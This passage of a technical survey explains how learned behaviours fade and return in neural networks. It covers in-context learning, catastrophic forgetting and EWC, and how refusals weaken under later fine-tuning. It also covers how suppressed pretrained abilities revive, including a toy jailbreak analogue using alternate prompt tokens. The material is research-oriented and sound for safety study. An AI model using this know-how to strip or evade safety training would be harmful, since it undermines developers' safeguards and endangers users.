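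But the original network had gone through a period of in-context learning, which could have shaped those second-layer weights. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve and copied its second layer at different stages of training. Copies taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences let a new first layer acquire in-context learning. Earlier and later copies did not, probably because the second layer was at first too undeveloped and later too specialised.

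In-context learning, in turn, did little to help the hybrid develop. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, in-context learning never appeared, yet the hybrid developed on almost the same schedule. Once well established, the hybrid also prevented in-context learning from developing. Networks trained for long enough on data that allowed only the hybrid never acquired in-context learning after a switch to the standard data, which allowed both strategies.

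The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". The strategies cooperate through the second layer and compete in the first, where more attention to the label leaves less for the drawing before it. In-context learning appears because it lowers the loss, relies on much of what the network is already learning for the hybrid strategy, and is faster to learn.

These experiments also bear on whether a lost strategy can return. A network with a finished second layer acquired in-context learning quickly when the new data required it. A network with a well-established hybrid did not acquire it when the data merely allowed it. A displaced mechanism may therefore be easy to rebuild but never return on its own. However, neither experiment quite tests recovery, since one started with a new first layer and the other used networks that had never learned from the prompt.

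### A minimal model and a change to the data

To check whether these ingredients were enough to produce the rise and fall, the researchers wrote a small mathematical model with four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d. In-context learning needs a, b and c to reach their target values, while the hybrid needs d, b and c. The shared lists b and c stand for the second layer, and a and d for the two competing roles of the first. With primes for the target values, the errors of the two strategies are

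E_context = ‖a′ ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

E_hybrid = ‖d′ ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next. A strategy therefore works only if all three of its parts are right. Gradient descent minimises

loss = (E_context + μ) · E_hybrid + α · ‖a ⊗ d‖²

The two errors are multiplied together, so reducing either one lowers the loss. The last term represents the competition by penalising a and d when both are large. The constant μ puts in-context learning at a small disadvantage. List d has 160 entries and the others have 20, so the hybrid is slower to learn.

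Suppose an unlearned strategy has an error of 1 and μ is 0.1, as in the researchers' simulation. Before either strategy develops, the first term is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. Perfect in-context learning with no hybrid reduces it to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. In-context learning, the faster strategy, therefore provides most of the possible gain, but only the hybrid can remove the remaining loss of 0.1. As d slowly grows, the competition term pushes a back towards zero, and in-context learning fades. If μ is 0, perfect in-context learning already brings the loss to zero, so the hybrid can't reduce it further and in-context learning stays.

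The researchers built the hybrid's final advantage into the model as an assumption, so the model does not explain where that advantage comes from. In the model, a shared part, a difference in speed, competition and a small final advantage are together enough to produce the observed sequence. The model also produced a brief setback in the hybrid's development when in-context learning was nearly complete, and the researchers then found a similar dip in the real network's loss curves.

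The more valuable prediction was that in-context learning would last if its disadvantage were removed. In the standard data, it has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, which is harder than the hybrid's task of matching the query with a label that never varies. The researchers therefore changed the training sequences so that the matching drawing in the prompt was identical to the query. This made matching within the prompt easier, while the hybrid's task stayed as hard as before because each character still had 20 drawings. In-context learning now appeared and persisted, with the flipped-label score close to 100 per cent.

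The same change worked in 12-layer transformers with MLPs, though the evidence there is weaker. Fading takes much longer in these networks, and even with the standard data it was incomplete when the runs ended. With identical drawings, the score showed no sign of declining. The altered data still allowed the hybrid strategy. The outcome apparently depended on how well each strategy could fit the data, rather than on its circuit efficiency.

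The outcome also depends on the data and the architecture. With fewer classes and fewer drawings of each, the hybrid developed so early that in-context learning never appeared. Some two-layer networks with MLPs lost in-context learning and later regained it, so the researchers based their main analysis on networks without MLPs.

### Fading without rival circuits

In-context learning can also fade without competition between circuits. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied prompts made of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, from which the learner must predict one more output. The training prompts use only a limited set of rules, so the best strategy on them is to assume that the hidden rule belongs to that set. This strategy fails on a new rule.

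They used kernel regression, which combines fixed features and so cannot form circuits. As the number of training prompts grew, the method first learned to handle new rules, then lost that ability as it memorised the set of training rules. Their analysis shows that this happens because the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorised one, and the method learns the simpler components first. In transformers, they substantially delayed memorisation by removing finer statistical detail from the set of rules without changing the number of rules.

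*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) likewise reports that in-context learning fades in networks that never form induction heads, and explains this as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. A rise and fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that one circuit has displaced another. The case for displacement in the two-layer network depends on the swapped layers and the attention patterns. In all the accounts, the training data strongly influence how long in-context learning lasts.

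### Evidence from language models

Few studies have looked for this fading in language models, and they do not show a lasting loss of ordinary in-context learning during pretraining. The clearest loss is of a narrower skill, recognising nouns and adjectives from their position alone, as a reader can in "the gluck is wug". *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) tested this skill by replacing the words with random embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a network's input, and training a simple classifier to predict the part of speech from the model's activations. In the MultiBERTs, a family of small language models with public checkpoints, accuracy on these invented words rose early in pretraining and then fell to chance. Pythia-1.4B, a model that generates text, also lost the skill.

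Weight decay did not preserve the ability to learn from the prompt in the researchers' small networks trained on synthetic data. Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps did, because the network could no longer rely on what it had stored about each word. When the researchers stopped the resets partway through training, the network memorised common words and still used context for new ones. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10 per cent of the tokens with random embeddings. Its accuracy on a logic task with invented words rose sharply, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it low. The random embeddings may have revived a suppressed mechanism or led the model to learn a new one.

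Ordinary in-context learning looks more durable. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that accuracy with ten examples in the prompt rose gradually throughout training. Meanwhile, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and from about step 16,000 many of them gradually became function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. None changed in the opposite direction. As in the two-layer network, a later mechanism seems to reuse parts of an earlier one, but here in-context learning improved during the change. Yin and Steinhardt also consider that these heads may perform both functions at once.

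In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how well checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo-7B, Amber-7B and other models could recognize a familiar task and learn a new mapping. They tested recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols. The two scores often moved in opposite directions between checkpoints, in some models more than half the time. Independent scores would also do this about half the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of competition. With correct labels, performance was best at the end of training.

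Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest large-scale counterpart to the flipped-label test in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They reversed the labels in eight sets of texts, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative", and tested checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 and Apertus, another open model family. The models switched repeatedly between following the labels in the prompt and keeping to the usual meanings. On one set of film reviews, the small models consistently kept to the usual meanings, while the large ones often followed the prompt.

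A related test used sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, so that a model could either calculate the next answer or continue the count. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The ability returned so quickly that it was probably suppressed rather than erased, although the evidence is only behavioural. When Wen and colleagues continued pretraining on data selected to favour calculation or counting, the model settled into the favoured behaviour.

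Fine-tuning can also change how much a model relies on its prompt. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined instruction tuning, the supervised stage that teaches a model to follow requests. They gave models prompts that contradicted facts learned in pretraining. Reliance on the prompt rose at first and then fell as tuning continued, even while scores on standard benchmarks improved. This resembles the rise and fall in the small networks, but it concerns facts stated in a prompt rather than a task learned from examples.

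*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning in three model families. The tuned models were much less likely to accept a false statement that simply replaced the true one, but the difference nearly vanished when a coherent passage supported the false claim. The tuned models could evidently still use the prompt but relied on it more selectively.

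## What learning a new task does to old features

In the networks that learned from their prompts, the old strategy still fitted the training data while it faded. Networks also lose skills simply because the old task drops out of the data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989, after teaching a small network the "ones" addition sums, such as 1 + 4, and then the "twos". Learning the second set wiped out what the network had learned from the first. Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) recounts that the loss was abrupt rather than gradual, and that Roger Ratcliff soon found the same thing in networks of various sizes and types.

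When a network forgets an old task while learning a new one, the cause is usually that nothing in the new loss keeps the old task's weights in place, rather than a lack of capacity. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out that a network trained on a mixture of the two tasks can learn both, because its updates then have to suit both tasks.

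By the early 1990s, researchers could test whether a lost skill was suppressed or erased by retraining the network on the old material and measuring how much faster it learned than the first time, a difference called savings. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a 1993 conference paper, describes using this kind of measure on networks that had first trained on many similar items. The prior training greatly reduced forgetting, an early hint that pretrained models might be more resistant to forgetting than networks trained from scratch.

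### Overlap, fading and readout failure

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting in terms of features, the patterns in the input that a layer represents, such as a curved edge or the colour yellow. Like much research on the insides of networks, it assumes that each feature has its own vector, whose direction and length determine how the feature appears in the layer's activations. The activations are the sum of all these vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its pattern is present. A layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, and they interfere.

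The share of a layer's space that belongs to feature i alone is its allocated capacity,

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

where φ_i is the feature's vector and the sum runs over every feature in the layer, including i. Take two features with vectors of length 1. At right angles, each has a capacity of 1. If further training rotates one until the angle between them is 60 degrees, their dot product is 0.5 and each capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the first vector then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, while the other's rises to 0.94. Masip and colleagues call the effect of the rotation overlap and the effect of the shrinking fading. Fading costs capacity only where features already overlap, so at right angles the shorter vector would have kept a capacity of 1.

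A feature can also keep all its capacity and still become less useful. Later layers extract it with a readout, a vector tuned to the feature's old direction and length. If the feature rotates by 60 degrees into unused space and the readout doesn't change, other features interfere with it no more than before, but later layers receive only half the signal.

Readout failure is a form of suppression, since adjusting the readout restores the skill. Lost capacity is closer to erasure, because later layers cannot recover distinctions that the activations no longer carry. The difference is less clear in a crowded layer. Masip and colleagues note that features there may have been arranged to limit interference, and once new training disturbs that arrangement, realigning the readouts may not be enough to restore the skill.

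### Which features are at risk

To see what moves a feature, Masip and colleagues analysed a toy model in which the features are known from the start. The model stores each feature as a vector, and a probe w, another vector, combines them into a prediction. While the model trains on a new task, the expected change to feature i in one step is

Δφ_i = −η · (Σ_j γ_j S_ij − β_i) · w

Here η is the step size, S_ij measures how strongly features i and j are active together in the new task, γ_j is how much the probe relies on feature j, and β_i is how well feature i predicts the new answers. If the new data never activate feature i, then S_ij and β_i are both zero and the feature doesn't move, although weight decay would still shrink it. The most destructive updates happen when a feature is active in both tasks but counts towards opposite answers. A feature that is active but useless in the new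 task can also be damaged, because the new task provides no training signal to keep it distinct.

This would explain an older finding that moderately similar tasks interfere with each other more than very similar or very different ones do. Very similar tasks use the same features in the same way, and very different ones use separate features.

Experiments with five regression tasks in sequence supported the analysis. Forgetting was worst when all the features were active in every task but only some were useful in each, and mild when each task had its own features. Adding probes made forgetting worse in the shared case because it left each feature fewer directions in which the probes did not affect it. Adding linear layers before the feature vectors had a larger effect, and the shared features lost almost all their capacity. Even tasks with separate features suffered some forgetting, apparently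 because the feature vectors had grown and the old readouts no longer matched them. Masip and colleagues suggest that depth has this effect because a feature in a deep network depends on every layer below it. Keeping the feature's direction requires coordination among all those layers, while a change in any one of them can shrink it.

They then studied a real image classifier, a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model learned two classes at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. They tracked its features across tasks with a crosscoder, a second network that learns a common list of features for several saved copies of a model. Accuracy on each pair of classes fell as the model learned later pairs. The vectors for the important features shrank, but the features did not overlap much more than before.

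Masip and colleagues tested whether the lost accuracy came from outdated output layers rather than from the shrinkage. They built new output layers from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. Accuracy recovered for the first pair of classes but hardly at all for the other four, so the shrinkage was probably the main cause. This counts against the idea that forgotten knowledge is usually intact but read out incorrectly. However, the test covers one small model, and the crosscoder's features are approximations. Two earlier layers gained capacity during the same training, whereas previous work, including *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), had found early layers stable and the damage concentrated near the output. If the two earlier layers still carry what the last layer lost, relearning might be quick, but confirming this would require a savings test.

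### Why new training hits the sensitive weights

In deep networks, learning a new task often interferes with an unrelated old one, contrary to what the toy model implies. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on one task and then another, in one case moving from classifying images to judging the sentiment of sentences. The old task's loss hardly changes when the weights move in most directions, but it curves steeply upwards in a few. Nearly 10 per cent of the new task's update, by squared length, lay along the most steeply curved 0.06 per cent of directions, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a random update.

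Near a minimum of the old loss, the damage is approximately

increase in old loss ≈ ½ · a · ‖Δθ‖² · h

where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change to the weights, h is the old loss's average curvature over all directions, and a is 1 for a random change. Peng and colleagues measured values of a around 1,000. An update thus did about a thousand times as much harm as a random change of the same size, and they found that random changes would have caused almost no forgetting.

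Their explanation is that training on the old task with weight decay leaves each layer passing signals strongly along only the few directions that task needs. Gradient descent computes a layer's update by combining the activations from earlier layers with the error signal from later ones. Both have passed through the old weights, so both are concentrated in those few directions. The old loss is sensitive to the same directions for the same reason, so the new task's updates fall along directions that affect the old loss even when the new data is entirely different.

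For networks without nonlinear steps, Peng and colleagues derive a lower bound on a, roughly L · n / (2r), where L is the number of layers, n is the width of the network, and r is the effective number of directions that the squeezing leaves open. A one-layer network has no other layers to cause squeezing, so r equals n and the bound is only 0.5. With two layers, a width of 100 and an old task that uses 10 directions equally, the bound is 2 × 100 / (2 × 10) = 10.

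The derivation covers only the first step of training, on data made by randomly rotating the old inputs, so it does not prove that the same thing causes forgetting in a language model. Experiments on image classifiers do support the idea. Forgetting fell sharply when Peng and colleagues kept updates out of more of the sensitive directions. With 100 image classes split into twenty tasks, adding their method to an existing protective method reduced the average drop in accuracy on old tasks from 10.7 percentage points to 0.9.

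### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used the same idea in a simpler form. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), attaches an imaginary spring to each weight and makes it stiffer where the old task is more sensitive:

total loss = new loss + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

θ_i* is the weight's value after the old task and λ sets the overall strength. F_i, the Fisher information, comes from squared gradients on old examples, and near a minimum it equals the old loss's second derivative. Estimating it can be cheap: *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that 200 images were enough on CIFAR-10.

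For example, a model with a single weight w might have an old loss of 4.5w² and a new loss of 0.5(w − 1)². Training on the old task leaves w at 0. Plain training on the new task moves it to 1, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 4.5. The old loss has a second derivative of 9, so with λ = 1 the EWC penalty is 4.5w². The sum of the new loss and the penalty is lowest where (w − 1) + 9w = 0, which gives w = 0.1. The old loss is then only 0.045, but the new loss is 0.405, barely below its starting value of 0.5, because the model's only weight can't move closer to 1 without raising the old loss.

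Adding a second weight, v, changes that. The old loss hardly depends on v and is now 4.5w² + 0.05v². The new task requires only that the two weights add up to 1, so its loss is 0.5(w + v − 1)². Both weights start at 0.

| Training on the new task | w | v | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0 |
| The stiff penalty on both weights | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
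| EWC | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

EWC makes nearly all the change in the weight that has little effect on the old task. A large network has many such weights, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected to find a solution to the new task close to the solution for the old one.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" introduces elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights according to how much they mattered for earlier tasks. It was tested on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier scramblings, and with an equal penalty on changing every weight, it couldn't learn new ones. With EWC, it learned the new ones and remembered the earlier ones. On ten Atari games, with each game's score capped at 1 for human level, the plainly trained network's total across all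 ten never reached 1. A network with EWC learned several of the games, helped by a few weights reserved for each game.

EWC has several limitations as a way to protect refusals. It estimates each weight's importance at the old solution, so the estimate gets worse as the weights move away. It also treats each weight separately, so it can miss a sensitive direction that combines many weights, none of which looks important alone. Finally, someone must decide in advance which behaviour to protect and supply examples of it.

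### How much language models forget

Post-training seems to destroy much less than the classic experiments suggest. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on 12 public benchmarks. They followed individual questions because a model that forgets 12 per cent of the answers and learns another 12 per cent keeps the same average score.

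Some of those changes are only luck, since a model may guess right before training and wrong afterwards. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share lost by chance as

(1 − A) / (k − 1) · (1 − B)

where A and B are the accuracies before and after. If both are 70 per cent on four-option questions, chance accounts for 0.3 / 3 × 0.3 = 3 per cent, so 9 of the 12 points count as forgetting.

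By this measure, instruction tuning made the Qwen 2.5 models lose correct answers to between 6.7 and 8.5 per cent of the questions, with the smallest loss in the largest model. They also gained correct answers to between 8.2 and 11 per cent. Losses varied by category, and the largest model lost about 15 per cent in one that covers sport and films. Reasoning training on small datasets caused small losses of 2.6 to 7.7 per cent.

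Narrow training on large datasets caused more forgetting. After training on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model OpenMath2 could no longer correctly answer 28.8 per cent of the questions, more than half of those it had answered correctly before. Models trained on a broader mixture generally forgot less. The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made no consistent difference.

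Even these figures overstate how much knowledge the new training destroys. Harmon and colleagues found that some coding models put a correct answer inside a program, and others answered with a number when the test required a letter. Using another language model to extract such answers reduced the most extreme losses but did not change the overall pattern. A model can also be counted as having forgotten an answer when it still has the knowledge but the prompt no longer elicits it.

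### Whether lost refusals are ordinary forgetting

If a refusal is one more learned skill, later training should wear it down as it does any other, and safety needs no special theory. The measurements of Harmon and colleagues allow an indirect check, because one of their categories covers moral judgement, law, truthfulness and safety. Dividing each loss by what the model knew beforehand gives the share of its knowledge that it lost:

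| Model after reasoning training | All questions | Safety and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, 8B | 53% | 54% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | 28% | 28% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 14B | 21% | 20% |
| OpenThinker, 7B | 20% | 17% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 14% | 17% |
| s1.1, 32B | 5% | 7% |

The two columns stay close whether the total loss is large or small. Knowledge about right and wrong seems about as durable as other knowledge. But the questions are multiple-choice, and a model could answer them all correctly and still comply with a harmful request.

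A small independent study from June 2026 tested refusals directly in a toy transformer. Its author trained the network on an ordinary skill and a refusal, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task in three nearly identical runs. The ordinary skill fell below 90 per cent accuracy within 20 steps. The refusal lasted much longer, failing at steps 210, 2,000 and 300 in the three runs. Although the failure point varied widely, the gap between the logits for refusing and complying shrank smoothly in every run, halving every 40 to 150 steps.

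A steady decline in the gap between the logits for refusing and complying can go unnoticed because the odds of refusal depend exponentially on that gap. A gap of 10 makes refusing about 22,000 times as likely as complying. At 5 the ratio is still 148 to 1, and an ordinary test would probably show no change. At 1 it is less than 3 to 1. A developer who checks only whether a model still refuses could therefore miss most of the decline.

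Three runs of a toy network with an artificial refusal cannot establish that a large model's refusals fail in the same way. The author also noticed the smooth decline only after the fact. Fine-tuning on a task with a separate vocabulary damaged the ordinary skill just as quickly, which fits the theory poorly because less similar tasks might be expected to interfere less.

The main objection to the idea that new training overwrites old features comes from language models. If new training overwrites refusals, its gradients should oppose those of safety training. The paper introducing SafeGrad, a method that removes the conflicting part of each update, measured the cosine between the two gradients, where −1 is direct opposition and 0 is no relation. The conflict grew as the fine-tuning data became more harmful, but the cosine could also be about 0.02. Yet models can lose refusals after fine-tuning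 on harmless data too.

A cosine near zero is weaker evidence against forgetting than it appears. In the one-weight example, the old loss has zero gradient at w = 0, so there is no conflict to measure at the start. Plain training still raises the old loss to 4.5 because that loss is curved. In Peng and colleagues' networks, estimates based on the gradient alone missed most of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement, while estimates that included curvature captured the early rise in forgetting. The near-zero cosine is therefore compatible with ordinary forgetting but isn't evidence for it. Such evidence would require measuring the curvature of the safety loss, which is central to several accounts of fragile refusals.

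Mixing old examples into new training is a standard way to protect both ordinary skills and refusals, which gives some support to the comparison between them. This evidence is not decisive, because the same remedy would also help if refusals were lost for another reason. For example, a more efficient mechanism might replace them, as happened to the addition rule in ungrokking.

Forgetting also explains only part of the change. Interference may account for a language model's lost refusals, but not for its ability to write fluent and competent harmful answers in their place. A network that has lost its ones sums, by contrast, gives wrong answers.

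## Pretrained abilities that survive fine-tuning and return

If a model writes competent harmful answers as soon as it stops refusing, it probably learned to do so in pretraining and kept the ability through safety training. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They found that fine-tuning often leaves an existing ability intact and adds only a wrapper, a small learned change that alters the ability's output.

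### Counting one letter by counting another

Researchers rarely know exactly what a large language model could do before fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues therefore built some of their networks with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. They trained others, with about 3 million weights, on strings of letters generated by the rules of an artificial grammar.

In their main experiment, they took a network that could count the a's in a string and fine-tuned it to count the b's. They also planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. If every string has exactly q more b's than a's, then

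count of b = count of a + q

and the network can answer every training example by keeping its old count and adding q. With q = 1, the shortcut works like this:

| String | Number of a's | Number of b's | Old count plus 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Training | 11 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Test, no fixed difference | 3 | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| Test, no fixed difference | 12 | 2 | 13 | +11 |

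On the training strings, the shortcut gives the same answers as real counting. On strings without the fixed difference, the network's answers still depend on the number of a's, so it gives a higher number for the last string than for the third, although the last has far fewer b's.

Whether a network took the shortcut depended on its pretraining. When only 0.1 per cent of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting b's, the fine-tuned network did well only on strings with the fixed difference. When 30 per cent did, it learned to count b's properly, even if most of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut. Fine-tuning seems to build on whichever existing ability is most useful for the new data, and it produces a wrapper when that ability gives the right answers only by coincidence.

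### Finding the old count

Jain and colleagues looked for the wrapper by pruning, which means setting weights to zero. Removing a weight w changes the loss by roughly −w · g, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. They estimated this change for the loss on counting a's and pruned the neurons with the largest w · g, whose removal should reduce that loss the most. In networks fine-tuned with small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, while accuracy on the new task fell. Deleting so few neurons can hardly teach a network to count, so most of the old mechanism must have still been there but suppressed.

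They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's output activations. In most settings, the probe could recover the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning. A probe can find information that the network no longer uses, but the pruning result shows that this network could use it again.

Probe accuracy did drop when pretraining had included little b-counting and the fine-tuning steps were larger (a tenth of the average pretraining step size, rather than a hundredth). In the compiled networks, the attention heads kept attending to the a's after fine-tuning, except when Jain and colleagues used larger steps and left out the shortcut. Fine-tuning can therefore change a mechanism more deeply if the data require it and the steps are large enough.

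### Revival

To see how easily the old ability returned, Jain and colleagues trained the networks to count a's again. This method, which they call reverse fine-tuning, is the savings test from early research on forgetting. Networks whose pretraining included plenty of b-counting recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with very little took about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count b's from the start and then had to learn to count a's needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the larger step size.

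Jain and colleagues call this quick return "revival". The reduction in training steps was smallest, about a third, in the networks with little b-counting, the same networks in which pruning had exposed the wrapper. Evidently, an ability can be intact enough for a small deletion to restore it and still need a good deal of ordinary training to recover.

In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues imitated a jailbreak by giving the network three different tokens that all meant "count". In pretraining, the first was used for counting every letter and the other two only for counting a's. They then fine-tuned the network to count b's, using only the first token. The network now failed to count a's when prompted with that token, but counted them perfectly when prompted with either of the others, provided that b-counting had been common in pretraining. Even when the prompt used the first token,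 a probe could read the number of a's from the middle layers. Fine-tuning had changed how the network responded to the first token without removing its ability to count a's.

They also tried to remove the ability deliberately, by training networks to give the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answers about as quickly as in the main experiment.

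### Removing twists from children's stories

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained language models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger models. Each story comes with an instruction that lists features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. They then tried to train the models not to write twists by removing every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data, sometimes also adding misleading instructions.

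Removing the stories did not stop the model from writing twists when asked. It still included one in 44 per cent of stories with the larger step size and 69 per cent with the smaller. Training on stories that had no twist despite an instruction to include one reduced the share to 12 per cent. A control model that had never seen a twist also scored 12 per cent, so some of these apparent twists were probably errors by the classifier used to detect them, which was 92 per cent accurate.

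Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on stories with twists:

| Steps of training on twists | Twists trained away | Never seen in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The model that had once written twists relearned them faster, although the control caught up by the end. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories and is very uncertain. The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence, because in the models that had lost the ability, the loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control models never reached.

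### How far counting resembles refusing

The counting shortcut favors keeping the old ability, because the network must count the a's to work out the number of b's. Refusals differ because a model can write "Sorry" without first working out the harmful answer. In this respect, the experiments aimed at removing an ability are a better comparison, and the ability survived in those too. Safety training also favors keeping much of the knowledge behind harmful answers, because the model uses the same knowledge of chemistry or computer security to answer permitted requests.

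The main weakness of the comparison is the data used to revive the old abilities. Jain and colleagues trained on the old tasks, so the equivalent for a safety-trained model would be training on harmful answers. They conclude that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper with superficially unrelated fine-tuning, but these experiments do not test that. In the main experiment, they also designed the shortcut to be perfect and easy to find, whereas safety data usually cover many topics and wordings. More varied data should leave fewer shortcuts, though no dataset covers every way of making a harmful request.

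Results from ordinary language models suggest that fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 small on a task it could already do, completing a sentence with a suitably larger number. The circuit for the task stayed much the same, and its parts produced a stronger signal. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examines tasks that the models initially did poorly, and reports that new circuits formed, mainly through changes in the connections between components. It isn't obvious which case fits safety training, because a base model seldom refuses a request but was trained on plenty of text in which people decline to help.

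The return of a behaviour also does not prove that the same mechanism has returned. In another experiment in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, the researchers damaged a circuit with misleading training data and then reversed the damage. The circuit they found afterwards had some new components. A fast recovery shows that much of what the behaviour needs was still present, but not necessarily the whole circuit.

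### Elasticity and data compression

Wrappers explain how a pretrained ability can survive fine-tuning, but not why a model would tend to return to it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models return because there is far more pretraining data than safety data. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a fine-tuned model's quick return to that behaviour when further training opposes the fine-tuning. The paper won a best-paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

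They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token the model gave probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. The average number of bits per token is the ordinary prediction loss in different units, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well.

Now suppose that one model has to compress two datasets together. The best single set of probabilities for both is their average, weighted by size,

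p = (|D₁| · p₁ + |D₂| · p₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|)

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the datasets. Let D₁ be pretraining text and D₂ a safety dataset one-thousandth as large. If D₂ always answers a certain prompt with a refusal and D₁ never does, the average gives the refusal a probability of 1/1,001. Encoding it then takes about 10 bits, while knowing that an answer is not a refusal takes almost none. The compromise sacrifices the smaller dataset.

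Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns what happens to both datasets when the model must also compress a small third one, D₃, which stands for later fine-tuning. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. With γ₁ and γ₂ as measures of how well the model compresses the first two datasets, the theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, as the third dataset grows, the fit to the safety data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes that the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more likely than the rest. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

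They compare the result to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, so

k₁ · Δl₁ = k₂ · Δl₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the stiffnesses and Δl₁ and Δl₂ the amounts by which the springs stretch. A spring 1,000 times as stiff stretches one-thousandth as far. In the analogy, the size of a dataset is its stiffness, and the stretch is the change in how far the model's output is from that dataset, measured by KL divergence.

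### Joint training and training in sequence

A fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again, so whatever moves it back towards pretraining must act through that later training.

The theorem compares the best compression of one combined dataset with that of a slightly larger one, as though the model had seen all the data together, so it does not describe training in sequence. When developers train in sequence, the pretraining text can usually influence later stages only through the weights it produced, and the order of the stages matters a great deal. In the example above, joint training would produce a refusal about once in a thousand attempts, but safety training at the end can make a model refuse nearly every time, even though it uses far less data than pretraining.

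The signs in the theorem raise a second problem. Ji and colleagues define γ so that a higher value means better compression, although they describe a smaller value as better, and they conclude that γ₁ and γ₂ both rise as the third dataset grows. Their assumptions imply something else. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities that the three datasets give to a response, scaled so that each averages 1. Since the datasets are independent, the slopes at l = 0 are

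dγ₁/dl = E[x₁ / (k·x₁ + x₂)] − 1/(k + 1)

dγ₂/dl = E[x₂ / (k·x₁ + x₂)] − 1/(k + 1)

where E means the average over responses. Multiplying the first line by k and adding the second gives 1 − 1 = 0, so

dγ₂/dl = −k · dγ₁/dl

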